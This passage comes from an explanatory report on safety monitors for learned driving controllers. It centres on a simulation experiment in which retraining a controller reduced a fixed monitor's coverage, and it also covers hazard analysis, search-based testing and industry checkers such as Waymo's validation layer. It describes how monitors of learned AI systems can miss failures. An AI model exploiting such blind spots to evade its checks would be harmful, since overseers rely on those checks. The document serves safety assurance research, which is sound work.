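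The replay repeats the whole drive because coverage depends on both whether the monitor detects the obstacle and whether the car stops in time. Feeding the recorded lidar data to the monitor and noting its alerts would have been easier, but it would have tested only detection.

The replay method is reliable only if the simulator reproduces each run closely. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran the same CARLA scenes many times and found that road users strayed by up to 59 centimetres from their average paths. The deviation stayed within one centimetre only if the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision. The replay method already stops at the first collision, but anyone who repeats the experiment should also keep the computer's load within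 that limit. A deviation of half a metre can turn a collision into a near miss, which the tally would wrongly count as a success for the monitor. A simple check is to replay every crash once more with the monitor off and discard the cases in which the crash does not recur.

### What the replay leaves out

In this experiment the monitor can prevent crashes but can never cause one. Its false alarms have no effect on the car, so they can't lead to a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues designed it this way to show that a safety argument can go wrong even when every intervention is beneficial.

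The omission is large, judging by the false alarms they logged. Depending on the controller and the traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1.0% of the simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that is an average of one alerting step every 10 to 25 seconds. Neighbouring steps probably belong to the same alarm, so there would be fewer separate braking events, but a car that obeyed this monitor would still brake needlessly many times on a long trip. Concern about this kind of behaviour has led developers to switch safety systems off. In slides for a February 2021 workshop, Terrosi and colleagues cite the 2018 Uber accident in Arizona, in which the test car's emergency braking was off to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behaviour".

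However, false alarms would not obviously have changed the controllers' ranking. C5 had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than C2 at every traffic level. That rate is per simulation step, so the number of false alarms per kilometre would also depend on how fast each controller drove.

The replay also ends as soon as the car has avoided the recorded collision, so a success means only that this one crash did not happen. A following car might still have hit the stationary vehicle, or the controller might have set off again and struck the same obstacle.

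### Results for the five controllers

C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers when driving alone. The table shows Terrosi and colleagues' measurements of their crash rates per kilometre, with and without the monitor, and of the monitor's coverage.

| Traffic | C2 alone | Coverage with C2 | C2 with monitor | C5 alone | Coverage with C5 | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
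| Double pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.130 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.147 |
| Double vehicles | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Double both | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the vehicle crashed less often with C5 than with C2 when the controller drove alone, but more often once the monitor was active. The reversal was largest with double the vehicles, the heavy-traffic comparison mentioned at the start, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. With default traffic, C5 had 42% fewer crashes alone, its largest improvement, and only about 4% more with the monitor.

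When paired with the monitor, C2 had the lowest crash rate of the five controllers at every traffic level, so a developer who tested the complete vehicle would have released it. A developer who tested the controllers by themselves would have released C5 instead.

Terrosi and colleagues also calculated the crash rate a developer would have predicted by combining C5's crash rate with the old coverage figure, measured for C2. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the prediction was 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% lower than the 0.174 measured in the replays. C2 with the monitor averaged 0.154, so the developer would have expected the update to cut the crash rate by about 31%, but it rose by about 13%.

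The monitor still prevented more than half of every controller's crashes at every traffic level. Training also reduced crashes overall. The vehicle crashed less often with C5 than with C1 at all four levels, by 45% in default traffic and 16% with double the pedestrians and vehicles. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show that both the controller and the vehicle became safer, but would not show that the vehicle was even safer with a checkpoint in between.

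Across the other checkpoints, monitor coverage did not fall steadily as the controller's driving improved. Between C1 and C2, the controller's crash rate in default traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre, while coverage stayed at 0.76. C3 then drove worse than C2, and coverage also fell. The only other case in which the controller improved but the vehicle crashed more often was between C3 and C4 with double the pedestrians. The crash rate fell slightly for the controller alone, from 0.68 to 0.64, but rose slightly with the monitor, from 0.204 to 0.218. Most of the evidence that a better controller can make the monitor less effective therefore comes from a single checkpoint, C5.

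### How much of this could be chance

Terrosi and colleagues don't report confidence intervals (ranges that plausibly contain the true values) or the number of crashes used to calculate each rate. Each controller made 600 runs at each traffic level, and a run ended at its first crash, so each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes.

If every run ended in a crash, the monitor failed to prevent 150 of C2's crashes and 240 of C5's with double the vehicles. If crashes are also independent random events, the fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.20, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. That would still be true with half as many crashes.

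The rise in the vehicle's accident rate is much less certain. On the same assumptions, the interval for the 18% increase runs from a 4% decrease to a 45% increase. Combining all four traffic levels gives an average increase of about 12%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 24%. This interval only just excludes zero, and would include it with half as many crashes. The four levels also reuse the same 150 trips, so they are not independent tests. In default traffic, the difference between the two vehicles (0.120 against 0.125) is smaller than the rounding error in the published figures.

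The vehicle crashed more often with C5 on these scenarios. It would probably do so again on a fresh set of trips, but that is not settled, and the 18% is the largest of four differences between two controllers picked out of five. The drop in coverage is better established, and it is enough to rule out reusing an old coverage figure.

Earlier results from the project suggest that the size of the drop depends on details of the set-up. The 2021 slides by Terrosi and colleagues also cover five controllers, 150 trips and four traffic levels, and give one overall coverage figure per controller. The monitor prevented 75% of C1's crashes, 82% of C2's and 74% of C5's. Coverage fell by 8 percentage points from C2 to C5, compared with 14 to 19 points in the 2022 paper, and was almost the same for C5 as for C1. Based on these earlier coverage figures and the average crash rates published in 2022, the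 vehicles with C2 and C5 would be equally dangerous. The 2022 paper does not discuss the difference between the two sets of results.

The slides instead emphasise the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score that combines a detector's hits, misses and false alarms. It fell from 0.68 for C1 to 0.28 for C5, which the slides present as the monitor moving closer to random guessing. That reading is too harsh because the calculation counts a success once per crash but a false alarm once per simulation step. A safer controller drives for longer before it crashes, so false alarms accumulate and lower the score even if the monitor reacts to each situation as before. Reporting coverage and the false-alarm rate separately is more informative.

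### One training run and no breakdown of hazards

None of these intervals includes the biggest source of uncertainty, which is the training itself. All five controllers are snapshots of one network from one training run. More simulated trips would make the estimates for C2 and C5 more precise, but would not show whether a second network, trained the same way from a different random start, would also have flaws that the monitor handles badly. The second network might lose no coverage, or might gain some. The experiment therefore cannot be used to estimate how often training produces such flaws, even for this car in this simulator.

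Terrosi and colleagues also did not sort the crashes by kind. Since the monitor never changed, the lower coverage must mean that C5 got into situations that were harder for the monitor, but this could have happened in several ways. C5 might have learned to stop for cars ahead, which the monitor handles well, while still hitting pedestrians who step out from the side. Or it might have driven faster, leaving less room to brake for the same obstacles. A wider sensor view might help with the pedestrians, whereas a speed limit on the controller would help if C5 was driving faster.

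Doubling the number of pedestrians lowered coverage by 3 to 6 percentage points for four of the five controllers. Doubling the number of vehicles slightly raised it for three of the five, including C5. This would fit a monitor that handles vehicles better than pedestrians, but each figure is based on at most 600 crashes, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results do support the expectation that traffic can be harder for the controller without being harder for the monitor.

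### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the driving experiment, including Terrosi and colleagues. Nor does anyone seem to have carried out the extensions they proposed, which include better-trained controllers and repeated training. Two studies from late 2026 address related questions.

The closer of the two is the robot-arm experiment by Guan and colleagues, which does not cite the driving study but tests the same idea of a fixed monitor and an improving controller. Guan and colleagues repeated the training with 20 seeds and treated each seed, not each attempt, as one observation. The share of hovers that the monitor missed rose by an average of 18.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 28.1. Using 20 seeds gives much stronger evidence than a single training run that the drop in coverage was not an accident of one network.

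It does not carry over directly to cars, though. The arm followed a script with a few adjustable settings, which the training tuned. Some of them governed both successful and failed releases, so learning to place the cube lower could also have lowered the remaining hovers. Guan and colleagues point out that a neural network might not link the two in this way. Undetected failures also became rarer overall, so their study confirms the fall in coverage but not the rise in accidents.

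*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) examines changes to the vehicle instead of the controller. The monitor, a "shield", replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It keeps the simulated vehicle further from every obstacle than the vehicle's braking distance, which it calculates from speed, mass and maximum braking force. If the vehicle becomes heavier or its brakes wear out, and nobody corrects the mass or braking force used in the calculation, the shield will underestimate the distance needed to stop.

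To remedy this, they link the shield to the vehicle's engineering models, so that a change in the recorded mass or braking force updates the shield automatically. They could not do the same for the learned controller, because nobody can tell from its weights what a change will do. After each change, they measure how the controller and shield behave together, including how often the shield intervenes, and retrain the controller if the results fall below set thresholds. Terrosi and colleagues similarly concluded from their own results that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

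### What a repeat should add

The most valuable addition would be several training runs. With ten or twenty networks trained from different random starts, an experimenter could measure how often coverage fell and how often the vehicle became less safe. Comparing networks that have had the same amount of training would also help. If their coverage differs by 15 percentage points anyway, a fall of that size between C2 and C5 may reflect ordinary variation between networks more than improvement.

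Repeated runs would also let researchers compare training methods. Terrosi and colleagues suggest using the monitor's alerts in training, so that the controller learns to avoid whatever triggers them. This could make the controller safer but might worsen the loss of coverage, because the controller would unlearn precisely the mistakes that the monitor can detect. Stolz and colleagues train their controllers with the shield active, so their setup would be a convenient starting point for this test.

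Every rate should come with its crash count and an interval. For the simulation runs, the experimenter can follow Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), who found in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, and so treat each run as one random draw. They then use the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded runs thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. For the effect of training, the experimenter should resample whole training runs, since the thousands of trips driven by one network all share its flaws. Trips that start from the same location should also stay together.

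To explain a change in coverage, the experimenter needs to record what kind of hazard each crash involved. The log could start with what the car hit, from which direction, at what closing speed, and how long the object had been visible to the lidar. The hazard classes should be fixed before anyone sees the results, but a class that looks uniform may still hide an important difference, such as the height of the cube in the robot arm example.

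Bulat and colleagues show how to explore such differences systematically by building families of CARLA scenarios in which only one measured factor varies, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars or the time between oncoming cars at a left turn. The same method could locate the point at which a monitor stops preventing crashes, for example by having a pedestrian step out closer and closer to the car.

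Targeted scenarios could also remove the need for an immature car. Of the seven driving systems that Bulat and colleagues tested, two hit the parked cars in all 12 of their runs at gaps too narrow to pass. Fully trained controllers can therefore still produce many countable hazards if the scenarios target their weaknesses. However, the experimenter decides how often each hazard appears, so these tests can measure the coverage within each class but not the hazard mix, which has to come from ordinary driving.

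Lastly, the test should allow the monitor to cause accidents. The monitor should brake whenever it raises an alert, in traffic where other cars follow closely enough to hit the vehicle from behind and react as real drivers would. The paired replay cannot test this, because the two trips diverge after the first false alarm. An experimenter could keep the replay to measure coverage and add a second set of trips in which the monitor brakes at every alert, then compare the total number of accidents over many trips. Trips in the second set should continue after a successful intervention, to check whether the car gets going again safely, and the experimenter should record how severe each accident was.

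## What an unsafe simulation shows about real products

Even at its best, the simulated car crashed every few kilometres when it drove without the monitor, so a company whose vehicles rarely crash could fairly question whether the experiment applies to its products. That depends on whether someone wants to conclude that an unwelcome surprise can occur, that it occurs through a particular mechanism, that it occurs with a certain frequency, or that it will occur in a given product. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that it can occur.

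### Four claims and the evidence for each

The experiment is good evidence that a checker's coverage can fall when the program it checks improves. Popov and Strigini had already argued that improving a program could make its checker less useful, and anyone can invent figures that show this. In the experiment, ordinary training produced the effect without anyone arranging it. Terrosi and colleagues write that without such examples, people might regard the problem as possible "only in theory". The evidence that the whole vehicle became less safe is weaker, because the difference is only slightly larger than chance could explain. A safety case that cites the experiment should treat the two results separately.

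The evidence for a mechanism is incomplete. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the controller learned to handle situations in which it had previously needed the monitor, and that the situations it still could not handle were too hard for the monitor as well. This is plausible, but they cannot rule out other explanations without a breakdown of the crashes by type. In the later robot-arm experiment, the mechanism was traced to the height of the cube, but that finding is little help to a carmaker deciding which hazards to look for.

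The experiment provides almost no evidence of how often the effect would appear. If the training run counts as a single trial in which the effect appeared, a standard 95% interval for that frequency runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval applies only to this network, trained in this way, in this simulator.

The experiment provides no evidence that any particular product is safe or unsafe. Showing either would require measuring that product's controller and monitor in its own operational design domain.

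### Objections to the experiment

Most of the usual objections are good reasons not to generalise the numbers. Few of them affect whether the effect can occur.

The simulated car was extremely unsafe, so its crash rates and the size of the reversal certainly don't carry over to a car that is fit to sell. But the experiment still refutes the shortcut of reusing an old coverage figure after retraining, because that shortcut doesn't depend on how good the controller is. A developer who wants to keep it for mature controllers has to argue that maturity justifies it, which is hard because maturity could help or hurt. Later updates may change a mature controller's behaviour less, which would leave less room for coverage to shift. But the hazards that survive years of training are probably difficult for any sensor.

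Full training also doesn't guarantee safe driving in difficult situations. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available end-to-end drivers, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 simulated routes with roadworks, pedestrians running into the road, or people hidden behind vehicles and buildings. LEAD's driving score fell from about 95 out of 100 on a standard benchmark to about 40 on these routes, and SimLingo's fell from about 85 to about 41. LEAD had collisions on 43 of the routes and SimLingo on 45. These are not accident rates, since the routes were deliberately hazardous, but they show that a driver with a good benchmark score can still fail often enough for its failures to be counted.

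A second objection is that the monitor was crude. It could only brake, and it missed about a quarter of the crashes even with the controllers it suited best. A better monitor would let fewer accidents through, but it could still become less effective with a new controller unless it caught every kind of hazard equally well, as a perfect monitor would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 99.9% of class A hazards and 99% of class B. An old controller creates 90 class A hazards and 10 class B hazards per million kilometres, which leads to 0.19 accidents. A new one creates 30 of each, so hazards fall by 40%, but accidents rise by 74% to 0.33. The quality of the monitor affects how often this problem occurs and how much harm it does.

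A mature controller may have a different hazard mix, perhaps one that suits its monitor better. Because the mix depends on the controller, coverage figures for one controller should not be reused for another. The mix differed between the two drivers that Sahu and colleagues tested. LEAD collided on 27 of the 75 roadworks routes and SimLingo on 34, but on the 25 routes with running or hidden people, LEAD collided on 16 and SimLingo on 11.

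A hypothetical monitor that prevented 90% of collisions on the roadworks routes and 30% on the others would leave LEAD colliding on about 14 routes and SimLingo on about 11, although LEAD had slightly fewer collisions without it. The counts are small, and these are two different designs rather than two checkpoints of one network. Still, an ordinary difference in where two current driving systems collide is enough for such a monitor to reverse their order.

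Weather also changed the mix. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit fixed objects on 18% of its routes on clear days and 48% on stormy nights. For LEAD, which also has lidar and radar, the rate fell from 26% to 21%. A developer who measured coverage with one of these drivers in clear weather could not assume the same coverage for the other driver, or for the same driver in a storm.

A fourth complaint is that the simulator is old, and the controller's design is dated too. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems now called end-to-end produce a planned path instead of direct driving commands, and that most learn by imitating good driving, not by trial and error. A monitor can inspect a planned path before the car follows it, which should give the monitor more time to act. However, the survey still lists safety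 assurance during driving as an open challenge.

Unrealistic graphics or a simplified lidar could have changed which hazards arose, but would not change the fact that a learned controller improved while a fixed monitor became less effective. A measurement error would be more serious. If the replays strayed from the original trips, and this inflated the count of prevented crashes more for C2 than for C5, the fall in coverage would be spurious. Extending the result to physical vehicles also relies on the argument that the arithmetic of hazard mix and coverage does not depend on simulation.

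Finally, the result of one training run may be a fluke. Training may have produced an unlucky network, but that network would still be an example of what training can produce, so the objection affects only how often such networks arise. Alternatively, two equally good vehicles may have looked different because the number of trips was limited. This would cast doubt on whether the problem exists, but the objection applies only to the rise in the accident rate, not to the fall in coverage.

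### Who now has to supply the evidence

Before the experiment, a developer could assume by default that coverage would stay the same, because the monitor hadn't changed and nobody had seen a better-trained driver make a monitor less effective. According to Terrosi and colleagues, safety arguments "cannot legitimately assume" that such surprises are rare or impossible. A developer whose argument depends on stable coverage must now provide evidence that coverage has stayed the same.

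The most direct evidence of this is a new measurement of coverage with the new controller. Comparing hazard classes before and after the update can also help, although unlisted and very rare classes limit the comparison. Better driving scores are not evidence, since C5 had those, and neither is a drop in how often the monitor steps in. With double the vehicles, the monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.31 with C5. A developer who watched only the successful interventions would have seen them fall by 41% and might have concluded that the car was getting safer, while its accident rate rose by 18%.

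A reviewer may ask for evidence of stable coverage but has no grounds for assuming that a particular update has made the vehicle worse.

How much evidence a developer must provide also depends on how the safety case uses coverage. If the developer estimates accidents by multiplying a new hazard rate by an old coverage figure, the whole estimate depends on coverage having stayed the same. If the developer retests the complete vehicle after each update and bases the claim on those results alone, changes in coverage do not matter, but testing the whole vehicle enough is harder.

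### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s about N-version programming. In this technique, several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a voting program takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few reasonably good programs should make an extremely reliable system.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson considered a program finished once it had passed 200 random tests.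 They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs rarely failed. Six never did, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, a figure implied by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence, and their test statistic was far beyond the threshold.

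Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated but affected the same difficult inputs. This fits the explanation Popov and Strigini later applied to checkers, that some demands are harder than others for everybody.

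Voting among the programs still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three, compared with 0.0007 for single programs, an improvement of roughly 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts suggest that the rate for groups would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

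The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of the technique, and from his former students. Like the objections to the simulated car, it was about realism. The critics argued that the programmers were students on a course, that the development process was too casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

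Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults did not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not tested for that. They said critics who claimed that a stricter process would have made failures independent needed to show it by experiment.

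Later evidence supported Knight and Leveson. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programmers had followed a process closely related to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group. According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion they had.

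Knight and Leveson advised against using several versions only in critical systems whose reliability analysis assumed that the versions fail independently. Airbus used dual programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310, and the A320 also had diverse software. But engineers could no longer justify multiplying the versions' failure rates without evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels for which people most want to assume it.

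The question is becoming relevant again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so easy to write that people are experimenting with writing many versions from one specification. Versions written by the same model could easily repeat the same misreading of the specification.

The precedent supports moving the burden of proof on the basis of an experiment as small and unrealistic as the one with the simulated car. But Knight and Leveson had 27 separately developed programs, so they could measure the size of the effect for their problem, and others repeated the work. The driving experiment has not yet been repeated, and the size of its effect has not been measured.

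### Learning about a strong agent from weaker ones

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind used immature controllers for a different purpose, which was to find the rare failures of a well-trained agent, meaning a learned program that chooses actions. They studied simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid body. Random testing can miss these rare failures altogether, even with as much computing as the training used.

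Their method relies on the fact that earlier versions of the agent fail much more often:

1. During training, record the situations the weaker versions faced and whether they failed.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict how likely failure is in a new situation.
3. Test the final agent mainly in situations with a high predicted risk.
4. To estimate the overall failure rate, give each result less weight if the method was more likely to select that situation than ordinary use would be.

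Random testing needed 198 times as many test episodes as this method in one of the two settings, and 3,100 times as many in the other. DeepMind (2019) says the method found failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone undetected.

The DeepMind method works only if weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. It is enough that the final agent fails in situations that also troubled its predecessors. A stable coverage figure also requires the proportions of different hazards to stay the same, or at least not to shift towards hazards the monitor misses. The method can therefore work even when a better controller leaves the monitor with harder hazards, as happened with the simulated car. In the invented example with stopped cars and pedestrians, a search trained on the old controller's failures would have found the pedestrian hazards, even though the old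 coverage figure was badly wrong for the new controller.

The assumption fails if training introduces a new kind of mistake, because the predictor has no examples of it to learn from and steers the tests elsewhere. The reweighting in the last step keeps the estimated failure rate correct on average, provided every situation has some chance of selection. But if the final agent fails mainly in situations that the method almost never selects, most test campaigns will miss those failures and their estimates will be too low. A developer can guard against this by reserving some tests for ordinary random sampling and checking whether any failures found that way had a low predicted risk.

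A developer can therefore use immature controllers to decide where to look for hazards in a mature one, but not to estimate the relative frequency of those hazards. Uesato and colleagues did not study how a separate monitor would perform on the failures they found.

### Checkers in products of 2025 and 2026

Several companies now describe an independent check on a learned driver, so the experiment's basic arrangement is realistic. But their checkers are much more capable than the experiment's lidar program, and at least two use machine learning.

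In Waymo's robotaxis, a learned driver proposes trajectories (planned paths with speeds) and a separate part checks them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this part a "rigorous onboard validation layer". According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer is an AI-based system that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo considers the layer essential because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

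Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a similar layer. Zoox (2026) describes a collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the main system's planned trajectory is safe, and that can intervene if it is not. The Next Web (2026) calls this a power of veto. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, the company's collision avoidance system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning and works from the raw data of the vehicle's sensor suite. The check may therefore share sensors with the main system even though its perception is separate, and a fault in a shared lidar, for instance, could affect both.

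NVIDIA supplies its technology to other companies. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* explains that the Halos safety system pairs the Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. Developers can adopt or customise parts of Halos. If several companies use the same checks with driving models that they have each trained further, the checks' coverage will differ between companies, and a coverage figure measured by one would not apply to another. Mobileye's two sensing channels, described earlier, differ from this arrangement in that neither monitors a driver.

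Unlike the experiment's monitor, a checker that examines a plan can act before the car is on a collision course, and it can reject a dangerous swerve as well as a failure to brake. But a learned checker is much harder to prove correct than a short braking program, so a claim that it might be perfect is less credible. If its developer retrains it, its coverage within a class of hazards can change even if the driver stays the same, so the safety case needs to cover updates to both the checker and the driver.

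A checker's coverage is also harder to define when it vetoes plans. A planner typically revises its plan several times a second, so a bad plan that the checker wrongly accepts may be replaced by a good one before it causes a crash, and a plan that the checker rejects may be replaced by a worse one. The accident-rate formula therefore needs the share of accidents that the checker prevents, not the share of bad plans that it rejects.

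The simulated car also could not show how Waymo's training affects the mistakes its onboard checker has to catch. Waymo runs a separate AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving in simulation and in road data, and uses what it finds to retrain its models. This should make the driver better. But if the Critic and the checker tend to miss the same things, retraining will remove more of the mistakes that both can detect, and those that remain would be harder for the checker to catch. This would happen even though the checker's own alerts played no part in the training. Only Waymo could test whether the two share these blind spots.

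None of these companies appears to have published a coverage figure for its checker, either alone or with successive versions of the driver. They do describe the kind of whole-vehicle assessment that Terrosi and colleagues recommend. Zoox updates its safety case before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. It uses simulation and road data to estimate how many miles the complete system will drive per collision, injury and death, and compares the estimates with targets based on human driving. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before deploying safety-relevant software updates.

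Such a process could catch an unexpected problem without anyone calculating coverage, provided the tests include the checker and enough of the hazards it handles badly. Zoox acknowledges that its estimate is not sufficient for very rare collision-avoidance situations, so it keeps a separate set of simulated ones in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver. An outside reader cannot tell from the published description how well this works. The framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification, as Axios points out in *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

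The assessment also has to count accidents caused by cautious driving, which the simulated experiment left out. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that in April 2024 a Zoox test vehicle wrongly predicted a collision, braked unnecessarily hard and was hit from behind by a motorcycle.

### Evidence for an estimate about one product

The makers of these vehicles already have much of the equipment for measuring how often updates cause unwelcome surprises. The additions proposed earlier for a repeat of the experiment apply to a product too, including several training runs and a monitor whose needless braking can cause accidents. An estimate for one product would also require:

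- Paired simulations with the checker on and off, using the exact versions of the driver and checker that will go on the road.
- Hazards that the driver itself creates, in the proportions expected in the operational design domain.
- The same measurements for a series of past releases. They would show how often an update lowered coverage, and how often it raised the accident rate.

- Records of the checker's interventions on real roads, sorted by kind of hazard. If pedestrians account for a third of them on the road but a tenth in simulation, the simulated mix is probably wrong. These records miss the hazards that the checker failed to notice, so the developer also has to examine crashes and near misses.

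The history of past releases is the most useful evidence for estimating how often updates raise the accident rate, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose a company tests 20 updates, each thoroughly enough to detect any increase that matters, and finds none. If the updates are independent and similar in kind, the company can say with 95% confidence that the chance of such an increase is below about 14% per update. A year of monthly releases could still include one or two updates that raise the accident rate.

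## Searching for interaction failures nobody has listed

All the measurements described so far require hazards that someone can name and then count or stage. A team can start looking for other hazards on paper, which takes little effort and shows what a simulation should vary. The team can then use a computer to search simulated traffic for combinations that nobody thought of.

### Listing interactions on paper

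At the University of York, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out a procedure for the paper stage. SACE has eight stages, and the second identifies hazardous scenarios. In outline, the team does the following:

1. List everything in the operational design domain that the system may interact with. This includes people and vehicles that its task involves, and also things it merely comes across, such as an icy surface or an unexpected visitor.
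2. Break each operating scenario, such as turning right at a roundabout, into steps. Mark the steps where the system needs to know something, phrased as a yes/no question, and those where it has to choose.
3. Mark the steps that involve anything from the list.
4. For each choice, tabulate what is really there, what the system believes is there, the available options and the outcome of each.
5. Write down every dangerous combination as a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision.
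6. Have an independent expert review the result, or simulate the scenarios to look for gaps.

At the roundabout, the car can enter or wait. If it enters while a cyclist is coming round, it may hit the cyclist. If it wrongly detects a cyclist, it stops unnecessarily and the car behind may run into it. The record of a hazardous scenario leaves out what the car detected, because a detection error is only one possible cause of a bad decision.

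These examples give the vehicle one belief and one decision. A car with a separate safety monitor has two of each, so its table needs an extra column:

| Cyclist present? | Controller | Monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Enters | Brakes in time | Accident prevented |
| Yes | Enters | Brakes late | Collision, or car stopped across the cyclist's path |
| Yes | Enters | Does not brake | Collision with the cyclist |
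| No | Enters | Brakes | Needless stop, possible rear-end collision |
| No | Enters | Does not brake | Safe |
| Either | Waits | Does not brake | Safe for the cyclist, possible rear-end collision if the stop was needless |

For each dangerous combination, the team can ask what would make the controller and the monitor wrong at the same time. A parked van at the entrance could hide the cyclist from both. A cyclist approaching unusually fast could leave the monitor too little time to brake after the controller misjudges the gap. The team can identify these causes without a simulator, then use them to help choose what to vary in simulation.

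Such lists have gaps, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can specify every scenario on an urban street. A scenario missing from the list gets no safety measures. Entries can also be too general. An entry for "walls" does not distinguish glass walls, which a lidar may not detect, and an entry for "people" does not distinguish children from adults. But adding detail everywhere soon produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. The guidance covers a system's interactions with other autonomous systems, but does not explicitly address the further problems that arise when several of them collaborate.

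The table has another gap when applied to a controller and monitor, because it shows that a dangerous combination exists but not how often it occurs. Retraining could make that combination occur more often without changing any row of the table.

### From lists to guided search

Even in a small workplace, a worker can behave in too many ways to simulate them all. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) models one worker, a robot arm and a mobile robot. The worker performs six actions in a row, each chosen from the same four, which gives 4,096 sequences. Walking speed and the two coordinates of where the worker puts a part down can each take five values, which brings the total to 512,000 possible behaviours.

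They first removed impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up, which left 266. The simulator then ran sequences with normal movements and calculated a risk score for each from the robot's speed, its distance from the worker and the force of any collision. An optimiser varied the worker's movements in the riskiest sequences that were not yet hazardous, to raise their scores. Like the simulated car, this workplace had flaws deliberately built in for the search to find.

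With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random sampling. With 300 runs, the guided search found 16.9 and random sampling found 17.2. A variant that picked sequences at random in proportion to their risk did worse than random sampling at both run counts, because it used too many runs on harmless sequences. Guided search can therefore do worse than random sampling, so a team should run a random search alongside it as a check.

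### Features that override each other

In a car with several driver-assistance features, the search can target the point where the car combines their commands. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) define a feature interaction as one feature affecting the behaviour of another. Some interactions are intended, but others are dangerous, such as when a cruise-control command replaces an emergency braking command.

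They tested two versions of SafeDrive, a system from their industrial partner, IEE. Each version had four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and automatic emergency braking. An integration component decided which feature's command reached the brakes, throttle and steering. IEE's engineers had written two sets of rules for this component, both meant to resolve the conflicts they already knew about.

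Each test set nine quantities, including the starting positions and speeds of the road users, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. The search looked for violations of five safety requirements, such as not hitting a pedestrian. One feature was responsible for each requirement. For every combination of a requirement and a branch (a path through the integration component's decision rules), the search calculated a score from 0 to 3 at each time step and kept the lowest:

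- Above 2, the branch has not run.
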